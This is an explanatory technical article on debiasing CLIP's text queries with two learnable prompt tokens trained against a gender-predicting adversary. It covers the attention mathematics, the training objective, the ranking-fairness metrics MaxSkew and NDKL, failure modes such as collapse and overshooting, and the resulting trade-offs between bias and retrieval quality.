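# Adversarial debiasing of frozen encoders with learnable prompt tokens, and its cost in feature quality

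## Frozen encoders, learnable tokens and attribute classifiers

Adversarial debiasing with learnable tokens is a method for reducing demographic bias in a pretrained encoder without changing its weights. An engineer adds a few vectors to the encoder's input and trains only those vectors to stop a second network, the adversary, from predicting gender, race or age from the encoder's output. Researchers have tried versions of this on image search, image classifiers and recommender systems. It takes far less compute than retraining the encoder, but the added vectors may also make the output less useful for other tasks. For example, an output that hides a person's gender can be worse for finding the right photograph or product.

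### Encoders, embeddings and CLIP

An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or the list of films a user has watched, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Training arranges the embeddings so that those of related inputs point in roughly the same direction. Other software then works from the embedding alone, so if the embedding of a face contains information about gender, every program that uses it has access to that information.

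OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, joins two encoders, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings share a single space. Its score for an image with embedding u and a text with embedding v is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and scored every image against every text, which gives 32,768 correct pairings and about 1.07 billion wrong ones. The contrastive loss converts these scores into probabilities over the texts for each image and over the images for each text, and it falls as the probabilities of the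 correct matches rise.

The same scores can sort images into categories. A user writes one text per category, usually from a template such as "A photo of a {label}", and assigns each image to the text with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy with it on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, matching an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled images. The wording around the label affects the result. "Boxer" alone could mean an athlete or a dog, and adding "a type of pet" helps show that the dog is meant. On ImageNet, the plain template raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the label alone. Extra words change a text's embedding, and a learnable token uses the same effect.

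Image search compares one text with many images. The search engine embeds its whole collection once and stores the embeddings. For each new query, it runs only the text encoder, then sorts the images by score.

### A biased search, and a user who cannot retrain

In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) used the query "A photo of a smart person" to search a set of face images from FairFace, a dataset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The five images that CLIP ranked highest were mostly of men. Because the dataset is balanced, the skew must come from the scores, with the query's embedding slightly closer, on average, to the embeddings of male faces. A small difference in average score is enough to skew the results because a search shows only the highest-scoring images from a long list.

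Whether this counts as bias depends on the query. Berg and colleagues accept that "19th century dockworker" should return mostly men. For their method, they assume a set of neutral queries, such as "a photo of a good person", whose matches should not depend on demographics. They concede that choosing those queries is a normative decision that varies with context.

Berg and colleagues say that users often can't repair CLIP by retraining it on better data, because they lack access to the original training pairs and have too little computing power. OpenAI released CLIP's code and weights, which are enough to run the model. Training the largest model of one design took 256 GPUs for 12 days, and training the largest of another took 592 GPUs for 18 days. For those with the data and the budget to train, Berg and colleagues recommend careful curation and attention to fairness from the start of training.

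### How a learnable token works

A text encoder splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table. In CLIP's base text encoder, each vector has 512 entries. The vectors pass through 12 layers, and the encoder takes the text's embedding from the last position, which holds an end-of-text marker.

A learnable token is an extra vector of the same length, placed in the sequence next to the word vectors, that doesn't correspond to any word. Its 512 numbers are initialized, and the whole sequence runs through the frozen layers. A loss measures how far the output is from the desired one, and backpropagation computes how a small change in each of the token's numbers would change that loss. Gradient descent then adjusts only those numbers, and the process repeats. Two tokens have 1,024 adjustable numbers, compared with 63 million weights in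 the encoder.

The memory saving is smaller than that ratio suggests. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* that the gradient must still pass back through the entire frozen network to reach the tokens, so the memory for intermediate results stays large. Only the storage for weight gradients and the optimizer's running statistics shrinks.

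Designs also differ in where they add the vectors. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) adds them once, to the embedded input. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) adds new vectors at every layer, and reports that the input-only variant performed markedly worse on text generation. Later writers use "prefix" for both designs, so readers may need to check which one an experiment used.

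### What one token can do to one attention head

The layers of these encoders pass information between positions by attention. In a single attention head, position i produces a query vector qᵢ, and every position j produces a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, each by multiplying the vector at that position with a fixed matrix. Query and key together give a positive number, eᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of the key. Write Eᵢ for the sum of these numbers over all positions j. Position i gives position j the share wᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ / Eᵢ of its attention, and the output of the head at i is the weighted average of the values:

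oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Now add a token p with key kₚ and value vₚ. One new number, eᵢₚ, joins the sum, and the token's share of the attention is

a = eᵢₚ / (Eᵢ + eᵢₚ)

The numerators of the old positions are the same as before and only the denominator has grown, so each old share becomes eᵢⱼ / (Eᵢ + eᵢₚ) = (1 − a) wᵢⱼ. The new output is therefore

Σⱼ (1 − a) wᵢⱼ vⱼ + a vₚ = (1 − a) · oᵢ + a · vₚ

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, use this result to set out what a token cannot do. Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to "smart", 30% to "person" and 10% to "photo", and the token draws 20%. The shares become 48%, 24% and 8%. "Smart" still gets twice as much as "person", and no choice of p will change that. (The derivation holds the word vectors fixed. In an encoder that adds a code for each position, a token at the front also moves every word along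 by one place, which alters those vectors before attention begins.)

The token can pull the output towards one fixed direction, vₚ, by an amount that depends on the input. This is a crude way to debias. If two texts whose outputs without the token are o₁ and o₂ give it the same share of attention a, the difference between their outputs shrinks from o₁ − o₂ to (1 − a)(o₁ − o₂), so the gendered and useful parts of the difference shrink by the same factor. The token can be more selective when its share varies from text to text, or from head to head. CLIP's base text encoder has eight heads in each layer, and a token could in principle draw much attention in a head that carries demographic information and little in the rest. Several tokens supply several directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes made little use of them, because the proportions of attention given to each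 prefix position were nearly the same whatever the input.

The restriction is looser when the encoder has more than one layer. In the second layer, the match between positions i and j is a product of two vectors, each of which now contains some of vₚ. In a simplified model with nothing between the attention layers, this product expands into four terms: the old match scaled down, one that depends only on the content at i, one that depends only on the content at j, and the product of vₚ with itself. The term for j lets a learnable token in layer one raise or lower the attention that a word receives in layer two. The token still can't change the matrices that determine how the content at i pairs with the content at j, whereas fine-tuning can.

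The effect of a prompt token also depends on the type of encoder. CLIP's text encoder uses masked attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a token at the front receives no information from the query. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that in masked models, such a token's state at every layer depends on the prompt alone. The direction it adds is therefore the same for every query. In an encoder with two or more layers and bidirectional attention, the token's state comes to depend on the query.

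Petrov and colleagues tested the limits of learned prefixes on small transformers. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy, and then tried to switch it to descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy on the new task, but a learned prefix reached 0%. When they trained a model on four tasks at once, with nothing in the input to indicate which one applied, a one-token prefix selected the wanted task with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two known skills, sorting and adding one, but it failed to teach the model a counting task. LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights, learned the counting task with the same number of trainable parameters as the prefix.

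Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy problems, and later work disputes part of their explanation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, measured attention in large language models and found that prefixes do change its pattern considerably. They attribute the weakness to the factor (1 − a), because a prefix with a large share of attention drowns out the input, while one with a small share has little effect. The theory is compatible with both views. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that a single-layer transformer cannot fit some datasets with a prompt of any length. They also proved that there is a transformer strong enough for prompts to make it approximate any reasonably smooth function. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*,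 likewise conclude that some of the limits can be overcome only by changing the weights.

None of these papers studies debiasing, but their results suggest that tokens will work where the frozen encoder can already produce an embedding of "smart person" with less gender information, and will work poorly where that would require a new computation. This limitation is also useful because, as Petrov and colleagues note, a method that can't rewrite the network can't erase its skills.

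### The adversary

The tokens need a loss that expresses "the output does not reveal gender". Adversarial debiasing gets one from the adversary, a classifier that takes the output and predicts the sensitive attribute. Training is a game in alternating turns. In one turn the tokens stay fixed and the adversary's weights change so as to predict the attribute better. In the next the adversary stays fixed and the tokens change so as to make its predictions worse. The two sides pursue:

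adversary: minimise (adversary loss)

tokens: minimise (task loss) − β · (adversary loss)

Here the task loss measures how useful the features are, and β sets the weight of the debiasing. If training succeeds, the adversary predicts gender no better than a guesser who knows only how common each group is. The task loss is needed because the tokens could otherwise prevent the adversary from predicting gender by making every output identical, which would leave the features useless.

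Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied this game to fairness. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on representations whose parts cannot predict one another. The idea reappeared in 2014 in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and a second tries to distinguish them from real ones. Edwards and Storkey directly adapted a 2015 method by Ganin and colleagues for learning features that do not reveal which dataset an example came from, replacing the dataset with the demographic group. They trained an encoder from scratch, jointly with the adversary, a classifier for the label of interest and a decoder that reconstructed the input. The classifier and decoder were meant to keep the representation informative. They tested the method on census records, predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, and on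 hospital records, predicting whether a patient will be readmitted. Over most of the range they tried, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the gap between groups than an earlier clustering method. They also found the game hard to balance, because a very good adversary gives the encoder weak gradients and a very poor one gives it uninformative gradients.

Their adversary read the representation itself. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, attached it to the model's final prediction, and showed that its inputs determine which kind of fairness results. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true label and Z for the sensitive attribute. An adversary that receives only Ŷ pushes the model towards demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions in every group:

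P(Ŷ = y | Z = z) = P(Ŷ = y) for all y and z

An adversary that receives both Ŷ and Y can already exploit any link between the true label and the group, so the model suffers only for what its prediction reveals beyond that. The result is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro had defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). For two groups and a yes-or-no label it reads:

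P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1

A perfectly accurate model always satisfies equalized odds. It violates demographic parity whenever the groups truly differ in how often the label is positive.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the update rule. They subtracted from each task update the component that would help the adversary, then added a term that raises the adversary's loss. On the census data, with sex as the attribute and equalized odds as the goal, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for the two sexes came within about one percentage point of each other. Part of this narrowing came from additional errors, as the false positive rate for women rose from 2.5% to 6.5% and the false negative rate for men from 36.7% to 43.5%.

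The prediction provably satisfies demographic parity if the adversary is optimal and still learns nothing about the protected attribute from it. In practice, the adversary is one specific network, often a small one. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may recover what a weak one missed, so careful studies train new adversaries after debiasing ends. A successful result also applies only to the information the adversary received. For example, when Berg and colleagues trained two tokens for CLIP's text queries, their adversary received the similarity scores between an image and a list of neutral queries. The tokens were added only to the text input, so the image embeddings did not change.

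### Measuring bias and quality

Demographic parity and equalized odds suit a model that makes decisions. For a ranked list of people, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, developed measures at LinkedIn that Berg and colleagues later applied to CLIP. They start from a desired share for each group, which might come from the population, a law or a voluntary commitment. The skew of group g in the top k results is

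Skew@k(g) = ln( share of g in the top k / desired share of g )

and MaxSkew@k is the largest skew of any group. Suppose the desired share is 50% for each of two genders and the top 1,000 results contain 631 men. The skew for men is ln(0.631 / 0.5) = 0.233, the skew for women is ln(0.369 / 0.5) = −0.304, and MaxSkew@1000 is 0.233. That is also the average over queries that Berg and colleagues report for gender in one standard version of CLIP before debiasing. A list with only men would score ln(1 / 0.5) = ln 2 = 0.693, the maximum for two groups with equal desired shares. The maximum rises with the number of groups. For seven ethnic groups with equal desired shares it is ln 7 = 1.946, so a MaxSkew for gender and one for ethnicity are not on the same scale.

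MaxSkew depends on the choice of k and ignores the order within the top k. The normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence, or NDKL, covers the whole list. At each rank i it compares the group shares among the first i results, Dᵢ, with the desired shares D by means of the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(Dᵢ ‖ D) = Σ over groups g of Dᵢ(g) · ln( Dᵢ(g) / D(g) )

and then takes an average in which early ranks weigh more:

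NDKL = (1 / C) · Σᵢ KL(Dᵢ ‖ D) / log₂(i + 1), where C = Σᵢ 1 / log₂(i + 1)

Rank 1 has weight 1, rank 3 has weight 0.5 and rank 1,000 has about 0.1. The values tend to be small. For example, the split of 631 to 369 has a divergence of only 0.035. A real list never quite reaches 0, because the first result belongs to a single group. NDKL gives the same value for a list tilted towards men and its mirror image tilted towards women, a drawback that Geyik and colleagues acknowledge. MaxSkew has the same drawback when the desired shares are equal.

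A random ordering of a balanced collection scores close to 0 on both measures, so a bias score means little without a quality score next to it. For search the usual one is Recall@5. The tester takes photographs with known captions, uses each caption as a query, and counts how often its own photograph appears among the first five results:

Recall@5 = (captions whose photograph ranks in the top 5) / (all captions)

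Zero-shot accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct. Recommender studies withhold from the model an item each user chose, then report the hit rate, which is the share of users for whom that item appears in the top k suggestions. Recall and hit rates measure only whether the right item appears in the top k, so Recall@5 does not change when the correct photograph drops from first place to fourth.

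## How two learned tokens debias CLIP's text queries

Berg and colleagues freeze both encoders of CLIP ViT-B/16. They place two learnable tokens in front of every text query and train them against a small adversary that predicts gender. After training, they discard the adversary and keep the tokens, which consist of 1,024 numbers in total. Their public repository includes the trained gender tokens, but its section on training new ones contains only the words "Coming Soon", so anyone who wants tokens for another attribute has to rebuild the procedure from the paper.

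### Ten queries and a set of faces

The training queries all have the form "A photo of a {} person", with one of ten adjectives in the gap: good, evil, smart, dumb, attractive, unattractive, lawful, criminal, friendly or unfriendly. Berg and colleagues drew on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that measures how quickly people connect a demographic group with positive or negative words. They avoided pairs such as "happy/sad", which depend on facial expression, and "beautiful/handsome", which are gendered, though whether "attractive" is free of gender is debatable. Their tests use 33 adjectives in eight wordings, so most of the test queries were not used to train the tokens.

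The photographs need only a gender label. Nobody has to decide which faces look "smart", because the training only penalises scores from which gender can be predicted.

The labelled faces come from FairFace, a set of 108,501 images that appear to be real photographs. Berg and colleagues seem to be wrong to describe them as "GAN-generated faces", the output of a generative adversarial network trained on Flickr photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021), in *FairFace*, report that they ran a face detector over a public collection of Flickr photographs and added pictures from sources such as Twitter and online newspapers. Three paid online workers then judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and a label stood if at least two agreed, so no step in this process generates an image. Hoepfinger (2023), in *Racial and Intersectional Debiasing of Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, a master's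 thesis that rebuilt the method for race, also describes the images as coming from Flickr.

The mistake doesn't affect the training procedure, but it undercuts Berg and colleagues' ethical argument that FairFace is "privacy-preserving" and avoids using people's faces without their consent. The faces belong to real people. Kärkkäinen and Joo used only photographs under Creative Commons licences, but such a licence records the photographer's permission, not the permission of the person pictured. In these experiments, "gender" means the gender that online workers assigned from a person's appearance.

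### From a photograph to a prediction of gender

The two learnable tokens go in front of each training query's word vectors, and the frozen text encoder turns the sequence into the query's embedding. The image encoder turns each photograph into an embedding u. With v₁ to v₁₀ as the embeddings of the ten queries, the adversary receives ten numbers per photograph:

S = ( s(u, v₁), s(u, v₂), …, s(u, v₁₀) )

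The adversary is a plain feed-forward network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and two outputs, which give the probabilities of the two gender labels. It never receives u itself, which has 512 entries. The network has 1,474 weights, not many more than the tokens have. Berg and colleagues say it can be small because it has few inputs and outputs. They expect it to find any linear relationship between scores and gender, and any reasonable non-linear one, but they offer no proof.

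The adversary can use patterns across the ten scores as well as their overall level. For example, if photographs of men tended to score high on "smart" and low on "friendly", the difference between those two scores would help predict gender even if neither score predicted it reliably alone.

Freezing the image encoder also saves computation. An engineer can compute all the face embeddings once and reuse them throughout training, because only the text side changes.

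### The training schedule

These are the settings for the gender tokens:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 vectors of 512 numbers, initialised with the embedding CLIP uses for padding |
| Optimizer | Adam, batches of 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 for the tokens, 0.0002 for the adversary |
| Opening phase | 2 epochs (passes through the data) for the adversary alone |
| Main phase | 10 batches for the tokens, 10 for the adversary, alternating |
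| Contrastive loss | captioned photographs from the Flickr30K training set, weight λ = 0.05 |
| Early stopping | when CLIP's performance on CIFAR-100 or Flickr falls below half its original level |

The opening phase gives the adversary time to learn how the scores relate to gender, since an untrained adversary would push the tokens in arbitrary directions. Adam, a form of gradient descent, moves each number by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. In one turn of ten batches, it can move each of the tokens' numbers by about 0.0002 and each of the adversary's weights by about 0.002.

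The early-stopping rule is loose. CLIP starts at 66.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and the rule would stop training only if accuracy fell to about 33%. It would end a run that had failed outright but would otherwise do little to preserve quality.

Berg and colleagues chose two tokens because each additional one lowered feature quality. They also tried putting the tokens after the words, adding learned vectors to the word vectors, and starting from random values or from a common word. These variants differed at the start of training but not significantly by the end. The lowest bias appeared within three epochs, and a run took about three hours on one GPU. Hoepfinger trained for ten epochs, which took about 24 hours.

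At one point the paper gives the source of the captions as "FairFace30K". This must be a mistake, since FairFace has no captions and the appendix names Flickr30K.

### The objective and its signs

The adversary's loss is cross-entropy. If q is the probability that the adversary gives to the correct label of a photograph, the loss on that photograph is

L_adv = −ln q

and training uses the average over a batch. Write L_itc for the contrastive loss on the captioned photographs. The two sides then pursue

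adversary: minimise L_adv

tokens: minimise −L_adv + λ · L_itc

Berg and colleagues write the combined loss as L_adv + λ · L_itc, with a positive sign on L_adv. Minimising that sum would train the tokens to help the adversary, making gender easier to infer from the scores. Their text makes clear that they intend the opposite, since it describes the tokens as maximising the adversary's error. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, use a minus sign in the same kind of adversarial objective, and Zhang and colleagues subtract the adversary's gradient in their update rule.

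Klein and Nabi (2025) make a similar slip in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*. They describe one method as maximising the adversary's loss by minimising the negative log-likelihood, although the loss and the negative log-likelihood are the same quantity.

Dividing the tokens' objective by λ = 0.05 gives L_itc − 20 · L_adv. This setting therefore corresponds to β = 20 in the general form of adversarial debiasing, which has a task loss and a weight β on the adversary.

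### What changes, in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates, the first for what all photographs of people share and the second for gender. A photograph of a man has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a photograph of a woman has (0.6, −0.8), and the query "a photo of a smart person" has (0.97, 0.24). All three vectors have length 1, up to rounding, so each score is simply the sum of the products of the coordinates:

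man: 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.77

woman: 0.6 × 0.97 − 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.39

The man ranks first, and an adversary that sees only the scores can tell the two photographs apart. The query needs a turn of about 14 degrees to lose its lean towards the man. If the tokens rotate it to (1, 0), the scores become

man: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6

woman: 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0 = 0.6

and the adversary can do no better than guess. The embeddings of the photographs are the same as before, though, with 0.8 and −0.8 in the second coordinate. A classifier that reads them directly would identify gender without error. The query "a man", at (0, 1), would still separate them too, with scores of 0.8 and −0.8.

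The method changes text queries and leaves the image encoder as it was. A search engine can therefore keep all its stored image embeddings and change only how it encodes queries. But the tokens have no effect on programs that use the image embeddings without text, such as one that finds similar-looking photographs or trains a hiring classifier on them. Queries run without the tokens also still return the original ranking.

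Berg and colleagues chose to debias scores rather than embeddings, partly because of Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg's finding that gender bias survives in the distances between supposedly neutralised word vectors. They call the result an "unbiased representation", but define this as blindness to the attribute over the set of neutral queries, which is a property of the scores. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) observes that CLIP's image and text embeddings both contain social bias, and criticises most earlier methods for treating only one of the two.

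### Overshooting into the opposite bias

The best outcome for fairness is an adversary that gives each gender a probability of 50%, for a cross-entropy loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the adversary gives the correct label a probability of only 1%, the loss rises to −ln 0.01 = 4.6. The tokens are trained to raise this loss, so a confidently wrong adversary meets their objective far better than one at 50%. But the scores would still reveal gender in that case, because reversing the adversary's answers would give the correct gender.

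In the two-dimensional example, suppose the adversary has learned to predict "man" from a high score. This rule stays fixed while the tokens are updated. The loss rises as the query rotates towards (1, 0) and keeps rising beyond it. At (0.97, −0.24) the woman scores 0.77 and the man 0.39, so the search now favours women by the same margin as it used to favour men.

The adversary's next turn at least partly corrects this. It learns the reversed rule, and training then pushes the tokens back. An adversary that had fully caught up would never have an average loss above 0.69 on a balanced set of photographs, because it could always ignore the scores and predict 50%. Overshooting therefore requires an adversary that lags behind the tokens. The short turns and the adversary's higher learning rate help to limit overshooting, but they don't guarantee convergence. Zhang and colleagues proved that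 if both sides converge, the adversary's input doesn't improve its predictions, but their proof assumes loss functions of a simple shape that neural networks rarely have. They note that convergence is hard to ensure in practice.

If the prompt tokens and the adversary keep overcorrecting in response to each other, the final bias depends partly on when training stops. MaxSkew and NDKL would not show the direction of the error, so overcorrection would look like leftover bias.

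Roy and Boddeti leave the adversary's training unchanged but give the encoder a different objective. The encoder learns to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output, which brings it as close as possible to equal probabilities for all groups. In their example, an attribute has three categories, and the first is correct. An adversary that outputs 33%, 17% and 50% has the same cross-entropy loss as one that outputs 33% for each, although its output is more informative. Entropy distinguishes the two outputs and is highest when the probabilities are equal, so the encoder would no longer benefit from pushing the adversary past that point. Updating the encoder also requires no attribute labels.

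Berg and colleagues used cross-entropy, and the evidence that entropy works better in practice is uneven. Klein and Nabi collected published results for both objectives, all from methods that train the encoder itself. In a CIFAR-100 test where guessing would be right 1% of the time, the adversary recovered the hidden category 80% of the time after training with cross-entropy and 16% after training with entropy. On census records the figures were 68% and 65%, and on German credit records both were 80%. The large gain came from a task with a hundred categories, so it is hard to know how much entropy would help with two genders.

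### Collapse, and what guards against it

Berg and colleagues warn that training on the adversary's loss alone can lead to another undesirable solution, in which every photograph gets the same score for every query and the scores carry no information. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025), which uses a linear regression as its adversary, describes the same danger when the adversary's weight is too high, because a coin flip would satisfy the fairness constraint but be useless as a prediction.

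Because the image encoder is frozen, the photographs keep their different embeddings, so a complete collapse is impossible for most images. The text embeddings can still come close to collapsing. When the learned tokens draw nearly all of the attention, the embeddings of different queries become almost identical, and searches for "a smart person" and "a dog on a beach" return nearly the same list.

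Debiasing also favors tokens that shrink the differences between queries. Suppose "smart" leans towards men and "friendly" towards women. Adding one fixed vector to both queries would correct "smart" but make "friendly" worse. Shrinking the differences between queries reduces both leans, though it also makes the two words harder to tell apart. In a deeper encoder, the tokens can change queries in subtler ways, but shrinking the differences is still the simplest.

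The repository's usage example is consistent with some movement of this kind. For each of two photographs, one of a woman and one of a man, it divides 100% between "a photo of a smart person" and "a photo of a dumb person". In the original CLIP, "smart" gets 33% for the woman and 29% for the man. With the tokens, it gets 48% and 43%. The two queries now score more alike, but the gap between the woman and the man has grown by about a point. This illustrates that bringing a pair of queries closer together doesn't necessarily make the scores for different people more equal, though two photographs can't establish a trend.

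Berg and colleagues protect the embeddings in two ways. The first is to train only a few values. Adding two tokens doesn't change the encoder's weights, whereas training those weights directly gives the adversarial loss many more ways to destroy the embeddings, as happened in their comparison. This protection is not enough alone because of the shrinking effect, and tokens trained without the second protection lost a good deal of retrieval quality.

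The second guard against collapse is the contrastive loss. If all captions had the same embedding, CLIP could not match captions to photographs, and the loss for a batch of N pairs would be at least ln N. With N = 256 that is 5.5, which the weight of 0.05 reduces to about 0.28. Raising the adversary's loss from 0.4 to 0.69 would lower the tokens' total loss by slightly more than a full collapse would raise it. The contrastive loss helps mainly because many different embeddings leave the adversary at chance, and it favours those that keep captions apart. A 512-dimensional space has plenty of room for such embeddings, since a query can lose its component along one gender direction and keep the rest.

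Berg and colleagues also tried to protect feature quality more directly by penalizing the distance between the original and debiased embeddings. This neither reduced bias nor improved feature quality. A likely explanation is that the penalty applies equally to every change, including those needed for debiasing.

Hoepfinger's thesis shows how easily a debiasing goal can come to resemble collapse. It treats equal scores across all non-physical queries as ideal, so each of twelve adjectives would get about 8% for any face. Berg and colleagues use a less strict definition, which allows "smart" to score higher than "dumb" for everyone as long as each query's scores have similar distributions among men and women. Hoepfinger's two models also lost some information that is visible in photographs. On 20 pictures of people in hats, the share for "wearing a hat" fell from 63% in the original CLIP to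 31% in both models, though that query still ranked first.

### Which queries ought to be neutral

Training cannot determine which queries should be neutral. Berg and colleagues leave that to a normative view, which they assume is reasonably concrete. They hold the neutral queries to demographic parity, which they call statistical parity. For CLIP as a whole, they refer to a conditional version, under which some associations with a sensitive attribute are legitimate and explainable while others are unjust. They acknowledge that this simplifies hard questions about what counts as legitimate and what a fair society would look like.

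Some associations are legitimate, but the tokens have no mechanism for separating them from bias. A search for 1960s civil rights marches, for example, should return mostly members of the minority groups who marched. The released model can be used in place of CLIP and puts the same two tokens in front of every text, including texts that are not neutral. The adversarial loss covers only the ten training queries. Any protection for other queries has to come from the contrastive loss, which covers only what Flickr30K's captions mention. *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the loss of attribute information as a critical limitation of earlier debiasing methods for CLIP, including adversarial learning.

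An engineer could add the tokens only to queries from an approved list. That would leave queries about the civil rights marches unchanged, but somebody would have to write the list, and the right entries may differ between countries and uses. Somebody would also have to choose the desired shares, which may differ in the same way. A 50:50 split suits a balanced test set of faces, while a picture library might prefer the shares in its local population. Berg and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels assume only two genders.

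A photograph of a face contains no evidence about whether the person is lawful or criminal, so no ranking for "a photo of a criminal person" can be right, however evenly it mixes men and women. Berg and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that applications that place faces on a scale of criminality are extremely hard to justify and may have no appropriate use. They include "criminal" among the training queries because CLIP will return a ranking for it whether or not the query is appropriate.

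## What the tokens did to bias and feature quality in CLIP

Berg and colleagues trained their two tokens in three ways: on the adversarial loss alone, on the contrastive loss alone, and on both. They measured gender bias on the FairFace validation set, and feature quality by retrieval on Flickr photographs and classification on ImageNet. Tokens trained on both losses cut the average MaxSkew by about half and lowered ImageNet accuracy by half a point. Tokens trained on the adversarial loss alone cut MaxSkew by more than two thirds, but also lowered CLIP's Flickr recall by a quarter.

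| Version of CLIP ViT-B/16 | MaxSkew@1000 | Larger gender's share of the top 1,000 | NDKL | Flickr Recall@5 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tokens | 0.233 | 63% | 0.104 | 85.9% | 68.1% |
| Tokens, adversarial loss only | 0.073 | 54% | 0.021 | 64.2% | 54.9% |
| Tokens, contrastive loss only | 0.247 | 64% | 0.104 | 90.6% | 68.4% |
| Tokens, both losses | 0.113 | 56% | 0.036 | 88.5% | 67.6% |

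### How much bias is left

The shares in the table come from inverting the definition of MaxSkew. With a desired share of 50%, a MaxSkew of 0.113 corresponds to a share of 0.5 × e^0.113 = 0.56. In a list of 1,000 faces, the gap between the genders shrinks from about 260 images to about 120 with both losses, and to about 75 with the adversarial loss alone. These figures are approximate because each MaxSkew is an average over many queries, and the overrepresented gender may differ between queries.

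If a collection has equal numbers of men and women, even a random ordering would have a MaxSkew of about 0.025, because the larger group makes up about 51.3% of a random 1,000 on average. All three kinds of token leave more bias than that.

Switching to another version of CLIP would have reduced bias less than the prompt tokens did. Berg and colleagues measured four versions, and ViT-B/16, the one they debiased, had the highest MaxSkew. The other three scored between 0.185 and 0.202. The larger ViT-L/14 scored 0.202 and reached 74.1% on ImageNet, so a user who can run it gets slightly less bias and much better features without any debiasing.

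They conclude from a wider comparison of nine models that more pretraining data is associated with less bias, but the evidence is thin. The models trained on less data also used data from other sources. One of them, a CLIP variant with an extra image-only training task, scored 0.231 after training on 15 million pairs, while CLIP with the same size of image encoder scored 0.233 after training on 400 million. Those 15 million pairs also come from the Flickr collection from which Kärkkäinen and Joo took most of FairFace's faces, so the test images may not have been equally new to every model.

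The averages cover 33 adjectives, including the ten used in training. Berg and colleagues don't report results for the 23 new ones separately, so it is hard to tell how well the debiasing carries over to unfamiliar queries, or whether some queries got worse. They also give only one number per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a point or less between two sets of tokens could be chance.

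They settled on MaxSkew and NDKL after trying the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which researchers had used on word vectors. For each text w, WEAT takes the difference

d(w) = (average similarity of w to images of men) − (average similarity of w to images of women)

and compares the total of d(w) over one set of texts, such as those about careers, with the total over another, such as those about family. The sign of the result indicates the direction of the bias. On FairFace and UTKFace, a second set of face photographs, the signs were opposite, and small changes in the wording of the queries could also reverse them. Berg and colleagues found MaxSkew and NDKL more consistent. Part of that consistency is built in, since neither measure can be negative and so neither can change sign.

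### The cost of adding untrained tokens

Some of the lost quality has nothing to do with gender. Before any training, Berg and colleagues added tokens that held only CLIP's padding embedding and tested the model again:

| Tokens added | Flickr Recall@5, tokens in front | Flickr Recall@5, tokens after the words | CIFAR-100 accuracy, tokens in front | CIFAR-100 accuracy, tokens after the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
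| 0 | 85.9% | 85.9% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 78.3% | 68.6% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 57.0% | 58.5% | 54.7% |

Adding two untrained tokens before the query lowers recall by 15.8 points. This may be because the tokens take some of the attention and shift every word two positions later, giving the frozen encoder a kind of input it rarely or never received in pretraining.

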